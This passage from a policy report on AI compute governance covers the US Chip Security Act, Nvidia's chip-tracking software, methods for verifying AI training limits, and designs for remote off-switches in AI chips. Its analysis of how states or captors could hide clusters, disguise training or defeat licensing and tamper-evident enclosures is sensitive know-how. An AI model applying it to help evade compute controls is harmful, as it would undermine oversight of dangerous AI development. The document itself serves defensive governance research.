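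Opponents objected to the cost and the security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers might exploit the tracking mechanism to locate or disable chips in sensitive American systems, since US and foreign customers buy the same products. Sponsors softened several requirements over the following year. By August 2025, the deadline for the checks had grown from 180 days to one year, according to an amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025).

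The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. In June, Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from Cotton's original in important ways:

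| Subject | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Required check | Location verification on the product | Any mechanism that can reliably verify whether chips have been diverted, including site audits, attestations by a trusted operator or timed replies |
| Reporting | License holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The Commerce Department may require a report when a check fails |
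| Further safeguards | The department must study them, and must require any it finds appropriate | The department must study them, and may require any it finds appropriate |
| Changing how smuggled chips function | Expressly part of the study | Not listed in the study |

Under the June text, a company could comply through regular inventories if the Commerce Department accepted them, so not every exported chip would have to report its location. The department could vary the requirements by region and company, and could keep a record of each chip's location and user. If a check failed, the owner would have reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism before having to report. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and the bill's other conditions were met.

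### Does the bill require an off-switch?

Neither version of the bill requires an off-switch. Cotton's original ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and the Commerce Department would have had to mandate any method it judged appropriate. That could have led to an off-switch without another vote in Congress.

The June 2026 text removes that item from the study, but the department may still examine any other method it considers appropriate. The text also states that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, reads a similar clause in the March version as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips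 function. The June clause is narrower, since it says only that the bill does not require an off-switch. It also preserves the department's other powers to enforce export controls.

### From the Senate to the final defense bill

By mid-July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two companion bills to the Senate's defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill that month over military action involving Iran and funding levels, according to *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* (MeriTalk). In November, the Senate version contained all three chip bills. The White House had commented on two of them without endorsing them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times).

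Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three measures in the final defense bill with few changes. At the time, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Eastland described a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests companies will still have alternatives to timed replies.

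The two companion bills address other routes to compute. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access from China. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented compute.

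### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia resisted the Chip Security Act in 2025 while developing its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it revealed in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Customers install the software on their servers, and it sends data on temperature, power use, faults and location to Nvidia's cloud service. Exame reports that the software can estimate which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

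Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software monitors chips but cannot disable them or change how they work, and that customers could at first decline to install it. Smugglers would not install it by choice. TecnoAndroid reports that the software includes cryptographic attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not for older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. Reports about Hopper chips probably depend more on software under the customer's control, even though the H100 demonstration shows that the hardware can sign a reply.

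In early November 2026, Nvidia made the software a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, shortly before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the software of all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI compute) outside the United States. Neoclouds must be able to show US export officials the identity and location of their chips during an inspection.

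According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, though that count includes other makers' chips and chips in the United States. Coverage will grow if the foreign neoclouds comply, but a shell company that buys servers only to resell them might never install the software.

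Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not published a timetable for the software requirement or said how it would penalize a company that refuses. In Southeast Asia, a new cloud company that declines to enroll at least goes without official partner status, which brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips.

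## How can inspectors find hidden data centers and forbidden training?

Inspectors who enforce a limit on AI training need ways to find undeclared chips and to tell what a chip is computing, and a location check can't do either.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that these concentrate on the first task, but they expect efforts to find hidden capacity to fail first.

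The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and require it to update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and governments would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner could not account for missing chips just by saying they had failed.

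### Why hidden capacity is likely to escape first

If monitoring fails at a declared site, the authorities can cut power to the building, and if tracking of new chips fails, states can halt production. Hidden sites have no such fallback, because the authorities can't shut down a site they don't know about.

Hidden sites also get harder to find as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and inspectors have many more of those to rule out. At declared sites, a lower limit means more inspections, but inspectors are still checking chips they know about. Cruder chips might eventually become good enough for a violation, and a state could make them in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centers inspectors would be looking for by then.

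The table below compares two limits on training. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's review set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. The training times follow Scher and colleagues, who assume that chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed. The last column gives their estimate of how soon a country could register its clusters of each size after the agreement takes effect.

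| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | What an observer might see from outside | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | A very large site with heavy power lines | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Cooling equipment too large for the building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling units like a hospital's | Day 10 |
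| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | Nothing distinctive | Day 100 |

If the limit on training is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, only large sites, which are the easiest to find, could exceed it within a few years. A site that looks like a hospital's plant room could exceed a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. If the FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years.

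### What chip counts and satellite images show

Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly 3 million. Researchers traced these chips to particular buildings using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden.

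Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, so inspectors know whom to question about those. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 12 days, but it is not evidence that such a cluster exists.

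The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts (MW) rests on one open study by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data center above that size in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence about the smallest site satellites could find, and intelligence agencies may do better than a classifier built from public data.

The 10 MW figure has a physical explanation. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off so much heat that it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building that small with one stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container cooled by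 ordinary air-conditioning units.

Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data center draws steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. An operator can also stay out of the utility's records by generating power on site.

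All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a cluster at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting places with a plausible reason to use a lot of power, such as every aluminum smelter, to check that none has become a data center.

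### From suspicion to inspection

People who work on a secret project may reveal it even if satellites miss it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these sooner than the technical layers, but they work only if somebody discloses the project or lies unconvincingly about it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. Their draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. However, a cluster of 100 chips needs few staff, and a state can choose loyal people to run it.

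Credible information could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under MIRI's draft, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. An operator could hardly remove 10,000 chips unseen in a day, but could erase software and records. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

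The approval rule is a serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries verify compliance themselves through their intelligence agencies. A veto would also be some evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules.

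A secret stockpile of chips that received no new supplies would become less useful as the chips wore out and became obsolete. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects states outside the agreement to fall behind for the same reason. Better algorithms counteract this decline by making each surviving chip more useful.

### Checking what a declared site is doing

The simplest check is to visit a site and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin such visits immediately, whereas most other methods need years of development. Inspectors can notice missing or extra chips and new cables, but they can't see what the chips are computing. They also learn about the site's layout and equipment, which a military or intelligence agency will want to keep secret. MIRI's draft would therefore allow less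 foreign access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, even though a state might choose one of those sites for a forbidden project.

Cameras and tamper-evident seals can reveal that somebody has opened a rack, removed a chip or connected a cable between inspections. Seals expose almost nothing else, but cameras may also expose staff and their routines. Much of the technology already exists, since the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues say engineers still need to design and manufacture some equipment, including tamper-proof enclosures for AI servers.

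#### Power and network measurements

Power meters show how heavily a site is being used but little else about what it does. Large training runs draw high, steady power, but so do climate simulations and other scientific computing. Ansari knows of no published study of how often power readings alone would cause a false alarm.

Classifiers identify AI training more accurately when they combine power use with network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic. In one set of tests, they identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise training as other work, and their accuracy falls when a developer splits training among several cloud providers. Ansari considers them ready to use with cooperative providers, but not yet with operators who try to evade them. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult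 against a state, although temporary access to the site's code would help by giving inspectors correctly labeled examples.

Even an honest site could produce too many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9 or 10 training runs and about 50 other jobs. Roughly five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the real training runs were permitted.

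A network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips, would give more direct evidence. Inspectors could compare the traffic with the work the operator has declared. But the copied data could also expose model weights, code and training data, so Baker and colleagues propose analyzing it inside devices that both sides have examined. Engineers still need to develop suitable taps and reliable ways to analyze the data.

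Inspectors could also restrict the network between chips instead of monitoring it. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow connections to everything else. These groups could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a model together. This approach needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three months, though it would need about five years to repeat GPT-4's training. Slow links are therefore much more useful against large runs than against runs just above MIRI's limit.

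#### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can check the records an operator keeps of its computing jobs by re-running selected portions on chips they trust and comparing the results. They then add up the chip time that the declared jobs required and compare it with the chip time available at the site. A large difference could mean that the operator also ran jobs it didn't declare.

The comparison has to be very accurate. If inspectors at a site with 10,000 H100s cannot account for 5% of the chip time, the missing time is equivalent to 500 chips, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 23 days. At 1%, the operator would need about four months. An operator could claim that a permitted job ran less efficiently than it did and use the difference in chip time for a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with fake code or data designed to pass a partial re-run.

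Re-running also exposes the most valuable secrets, because inspectors need the code and data and may need saved copies of the model. Scher and Thiergart would re-run the computation in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the secrets, which they call "a tall order". MIRI's draft would also require operators to submit their code and data before any permitted run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list.

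#### Confirming that chips stay off

If the other methods don't provide enough assurance, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. A meter on the main power supply would reveal a restart. Because the chips are idle, the check exposes almost nothing about the owner's work, and it needs little beyond inspectors, meters and seals. Inspectors would still have to check that the racks contained real chips, not dummies like those in the Super Micro case.

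Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for declared sites, but the owner loses every legitimate use of the chips. Shutdown also leaves little time to react if the owner expels the inspectors and restores the power. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could then reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 28 hours, unless an off-switch in the chips prevented them from restarting.

### A forbidden run at a declared cluster

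Suppose a partner declares 10,000 H100s for running existing models and then secretly starts training a new one. At the speed assumed in the table, the run passes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which it needs approval, after 17 minutes. It passes the 10<sup>24</sup> limit after 28 hours. Repeating GPT-4's training would take 23 days.

How soon a warning appears depends on which detection methods are in place. The timings below are rough estimates for this hypothetical case, and nobody has tested such a system against a determined state.

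| Sign of the run | When it could appear | How the partner might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody opens a rack or bypasses a link limit | Before the run begins | Train within one group of chips |
| Training traffic between chips | Within minutes | Reduce or disguise the traffic |
| Steadier power use | Within hours | Keep power use steady beforehand |
| Chip time that the declared work cannot explain | At the next audit | Overstate the time that permitted jobs need |
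| A report from an employee | At any time, or never | Tell as few people as possible |

Only the first three signs are likely to appear before the run passes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Of these, a broken seal is the easiest to interpret, because the partner has no permitted reason to remove a link limit. A change in power use might only mean that the service has more customers.

The partner probably wants a model much larger than the limit allows, so a later warning could still be useful. In the earlier model of deterrence, the response had to come before the diverter obtained about 27% of the gain. If the partner repeats GPT-4's training and its gain grows evenly during the run, inspectors and governments have about six days. A weekly audit might come in time, but a monthly one usually would not. If the AI model has no value until training ends, inspectors and governments have most of the 23-day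 run.

A more patient partner could use only 1,000 of the chips. The change in power and traffic would be much smaller and harder to notice amid the permitted work. But the run would take 12 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and almost eight months to match GPT-4, which would give auditors and whistleblowers more time.

### Distributed training and large-scale inference

Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Each site would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. At the extreme, 63 groups of 16 H100s would have as much computing power as a cluster of 1,000, but no group would be large enough to require declaration under MIRI's draft. At full efficiency, they could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days. Slow connections between the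 sites would lengthen the run by an amount that depends on the training method.

Sites that train a model together have to exchange data, which inspectors can look for. In an ordinary cluster this traffic stays inside the building, but distributed training sends some of it over outside connections. Training methods that need less communication make this traffic harder to detect and limits on the links between sites less effective. MIRI's draft forbids owners to connect small groups of chips into a larger cluster or move them between sites to avoid monitoring. It also restricts research on distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities.

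Inspectors who know where the chips are may still be unable to tell permitted inference (running a finished model) from forbidden inference. A model that answers customers' questions can produce similar power use and network traffic to one that helps design a more powerful AI. Link limits don't help, because they deliberately leave enough capacity for inference. An operator can also divide the work into separate jobs that need no connection.

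To tell the difference, inspectors would have to examine what users ask and what the model answers, which could expose private conversations, trade secrets or military plans. AI companies already monitor some use of their models, for example to stop people from designing biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. Their draft focuses on training partly because they judged in 2025 that existing models could not yet do much to help create superintelligence, a reason that weakens as models get better at AI research.

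Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one secure data center and monitoring it closely. Inspectors would then know where all the model's inference took place, though they would still have to judge what it was for. If someone copied the weights to a hidden site, inspectors would no longer know where all the inference took place.

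## How can AI chips be disabled from a distance, and how secure is it?

An off-switch inside AI chips would let their owner, or an authority that the parties have agreed on, stop the chips without entering the data center. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run may have no way to get into the building and stop it, and a host government or an army that has seized a data center will keep the owner's staff away from the power supply. Off-switches for AI chips exist only as designs so far.

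### Stop commands and expiring licenses

The authority could send a command that stops the chips, or it could issue licenses that expire and then decline to renew them.

A remote shutdown command has to reach the chips to work, so a captor can keep them running by unplugging the network cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send a stop signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Expiring licenses avoid this problem, because chips that are cut off from the network can't get new licenses and stop when the old ones run out.

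*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that with offline licensing, a chip can check a license by itself, and the owner can deliver new licenses by hand to a site that stays off the internet. A location check based on timed replies cannot cover such a site.

### Offline licensing step by step

O'Gara and colleagues divide offline licensing into three parts: a license, a meter that tracks the chip's use, and an action that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. In Petrie's 2025 design, they work together as follows:

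1. The authority creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which signs licenses. The manufacturer builds the public key, which can only check signatures, into the chip's circuits.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that number and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature. If it is genuine, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
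5. The allowance counts down as the chip works.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new license. In other designs, it slows down instead.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same license twice, because the chip generates a new number for each request. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches one from an earlier license at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after five years of use on a million chips. A thief would gain nothing by reading the public key out of a chip, since that key cannot sign licenses. Location verification is more vulnerable to key theft, because every chip has to protect a private key.

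The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory. A license measured in days needs a clock that the holder cannot slow down. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because all AI chips can count them. Its example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

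### How much can a captor do before the licenses expire?

Suppose a captor takes over 100,000 chips, each rated at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. If the captor gets 40% of the rated speed, the cluster yields

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day.

| License time left at capture | FLOP available to the captor | Equivalent in GPT-4 training runs |
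|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.2 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16 |

Whether a 30-day license is short enough depends on what the captor wants to train. In 30 days, the captor could complete only a tenth of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run, but repeating GPT-4's training would take just six days. In the earlier model of deterrence, the response had to come before the captor obtained about 27% of the gain. If the gain grows evenly during the run, the chips would have to stop within about 78 days to deter the larger run and within a day and a half to deter the smaller one.

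A host government that plans a seizure can time it for the day after the licenses are renewed. The authority can reduce that advantage by spreading the renewal dates evenly over the month. Some chips would then stop on the first day after the seizure and others on the thirtieth, and the government would get about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP whichever day it chose.

Cutting the power may help even more, because in the 2025 design the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip powers up. Departing staff could therefore cancel the remaining allowance by shutting off the electricity, and an invasion might do the same by damaging the grid. But a host that quietly took over the management with the machines still running would keep the whole allowance.

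Stored licenses are another risk. Petrie's 2024 design lets an owner store unused licenses, which survive a power cut, so a captor who found three months' worth could use them all. The authority could refuse to issue more until the chips provide signed evidence that they have used the earlier ones. Under the 2025 design, an owner cannot store licenses because each one is tied to a fresh random number. The authority would still have to limit how often it signs licenses, or an owner could build up a large allowance on chips that stay powered.

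### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

Leaders may be more willing to order a slowdown than a full stop because it does less harm if the authority makes a mistake. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which chips without a license fall to 1% of their normal performance. In the example above, the cluster would need about 19 months to repeat GPT-4's training, but it could still run some small services.

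Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that slow a chip by restricting its access to its own memory. They tested the idea in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data center chip. Shrinking a shared memory cache to an eighth of its size slowed a model's prompt processing by up to 80% but hardly affected how fast it generated an answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation instead. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

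The simulations covered only running finished models, so they don't show how much training would slow down. Even if training also slowed by 80%, the captured cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in 29 days instead of six. That might give investigators time to check whether an alarm was false, but it would not deter a captor who could wait a month.

### Firmware on existing chips

Petrie's 2024 proposal would add licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary protections. The chip runs only firmware with a valid signature and can block a return to an older version.

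Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. Governments could make the update a condition of buying more chips. But that condition would have little effect on a smuggler's customer, who could keep the old firmware and continue using the chips without a license.

The quick rollout of offline licensing did not happen. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), it does not exist on current hardware, and engineers cannot add it to chips that lack certain firmware. Many chips already in use will therefore remain outside any licensing scheme for as long as they are useful.

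### Thousands of security blocks

If a chip had only one check, an attacker would need to defeat only that one. The 2025 design would instead scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each new chip. Each block has its own random number, license and countdown, and controls a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data. Anyone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

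The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 transistors for the whole block. At that limit, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough for each block, because smartcards and payment terminals need a lot of extra circuitry to resist tampering. But even if each block needed three times as many, all the blocks together would make up only 1.5% of the chip. Designing and testing the blocks would probably be harder than fitting them on the chip, since a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

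### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts the check in a separate "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a sealed enclosure protects them both. Because the processor can see the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, it could enforce a license and also check how large a training run is or which other chips are taking part.

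This makes FlexHEG more useful than a plain off-switch in an agreement that permits some training. The guarantee processor could issue a signed certificate that a run had stayed within the limit, without revealing the developer's code or data to inspectors. However, it could slow the chip down, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of the overall effect on performance. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power.

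The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip without giving an intruder a way in. Technicians need to be able to repair the machines inside. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have more than 50 interruptions a day. Only some would require opening an enclosure, but inspectors would still have to tell repairs from tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside each enclosure so that it can stay shut when a few fail.

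| Design | What it can control | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Whether the chip runs | Could reach some chips already in use | Weakest against physical tampering |
| Security blocks | Whether the chip runs | No single check to defeat | Requires a new chip design |
| Guarantee processor | Whether the chip runs and what it computes | Can verify rules without revealing secrets | Relies heavily on one enclosure |

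### What exists and how long the rest would take

In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set out a plan to demonstrate prototypes of such chips by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use in detail. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

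Some of the parts needed to disable chips remotely are already commercial products. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a digital license to unlock certain processor functions. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Those enclosures protect small security processors, though, and engineers would have to adapt them to AI chips, which produce a lot of heat.

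Petrie and Aarne expect FlexHEG to take two to four years if engineers can add it to existing chips easily. If it has to be part of a new chip, they estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, its new chips would displace the old ones between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Security blocks would face similar delays, since they also require new chips.

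The old chips may be too slow for the largest training runs of the 2030s, but a large stock of them could still support smaller projects. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the share of compute outside the scheme would shrink only as newer chips came into use.

### Can someone who holds the chips defeat the switch?

The security of remote disabling depends on the attacker's resources and on whether the attacker minds being caught. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid a licensing rule, well-funded groups, and states. The companies would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and careful testing can largely prevent. Well-funded groups could also physically tamper with some chips, and states have the laboratories to study and alter individual circuits.

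Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters because anyone who seizes chips needs many working ones for a large training run. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to protect 10,000 or more chips against a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Such a project could spend $100,000 per chip (about three times the price of an H100) on 10,000 chips, or $10,000 per chip on 100,000 chips.

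Unlocking chips also takes time. If a state had 50 teams that could each unlock one chip a day, it would need 20 days to unlock 1,000 chips but five and a half years to unlock 100,000. At the speed assumed in the license example, the 1,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and 19 months to repeat GPT-4's training. Hardware protection is therefore much better at preventing large training runs than small ones.

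This reasoning fails if the attacker finds a flaw that every chip shares. A state could then unlock all its chips with little extra effort. Using several kinds of security block would help, because a flaw in one kind would not necessarily affect the others.

A state that helps design or manufacture the chips could also plant a weakness in advance. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips to look for unauthorized changes, though Petrie and Aarne warn that subtle weaknesses may be very hard to find.

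### When evidence of tampering is enough

No enclosure is tamper-proof. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has interfered with it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the chip. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim for tamper evidence, much as nuclear inspectors do.

That standard fits cases where a treaty member or project partner wants to cheat without being caught. If the cheater breaks one seal in a hundred and inspectors check 200 chips at random, the inspectors have about an 87% chance of finding at least one broken seal. The cheater therefore risks exposure long before it has enough chips for a large run.

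Tamper evidence does little against a host that has openly seized the site, or against an invader, because neither is trying to hide its tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that an enclosure should be tamper-responsive if it has to guarantee how chips will behave. A state might defeat a tamper-responsive enclosure too, so an owner should treat an off-switch as a way to delay a captor and raise its costs. Even a delay of several months could be valuable if it lasted until the site was recovered through diplomacy or force, or until the chips became outdated.

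### What happens if someone steals or destroys the keys?

Outsiders could attack the authority that controls the chips. The consequences depend on the type of off-switch.

If chips obey stop commands, anyone who steals the signing key could stop everyone's chips at once. Under offline licensing, someone who steals the licensing key could issue unlimited licenses to keep captured and smuggled chips running, but could not stop anyone else's chips. To cause a general shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or prevent the authority from issuing licenses until the existing ones ran out.

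Manufacturers also hold the key that signs firmware. A thief could use it to make altered firmware look genuine, and that firmware could remove the licensing check or disable the chips. Off-switches that don't rely on firmware would reduce the risk of someone removing the check, but not the risk of someone disabling the chips, since chips need firmware for other purposes.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign each license. (Which parties should hold the keys is a political question for a later section.) The signing rule has to balance theft against loss. Suppose there are three keys, each with a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of permanent loss in a given year, and suppose these events are independent:

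| Keys needed to sign | Chance that thieves can issue licenses | Chance that nobody can issue licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5.9% | 0.001% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.001% | 5.9% |

Requiring two of the three keys makes both disasters unlikely. The risks would be higher if all the key holders used the same equipment, because one flaw could then expose every key.

### Accidental shutdowns

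A broken network link, a software fault or a lost key could disable chips whose owners have followed every rule. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days, to give the authority time to restore the connection or deliver new licenses by satellite or by hand.

Anyone who seizes the site could use the same reserve. If an owner keeps seven days of allowance on 100,000 chips, the site can run for a week without the license server, but a captor gets enough compute to repeat GPT-4's training. With one day of allowance, a captor gets a fifth of that compute, but a two-day server failure stops the whole site. The chips cost about $31,000 each, or $3.1 billion in total, so if they last five years, each idle day would waste about $1.7 million of that.

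A chip's allowance resets when it loses power, so a brief local blackout could also become a longer outage. Restarting 100,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each would take a billion new licenses. Local backup power would make such an outage less likely, although a captor could use it to keep the chips running during a seizure.

Authorities could adjust each data center's reserve of licenses to the risk. A data center in a stable allied country might hold a month's worth, while one near a hostile border might hold a day's worth and keep a standby link to the license server. Authorities would have to shorten the reserve before a crisis, since they cannot take back licenses that the chips already have.

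### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried before to build control into commercial chips. In 1993, it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held half of the key needed to decrypt them. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The government kept the encryption method secret, and civil liberties groups and technology companies objected to the plan. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the plan had collapsed by 1996.

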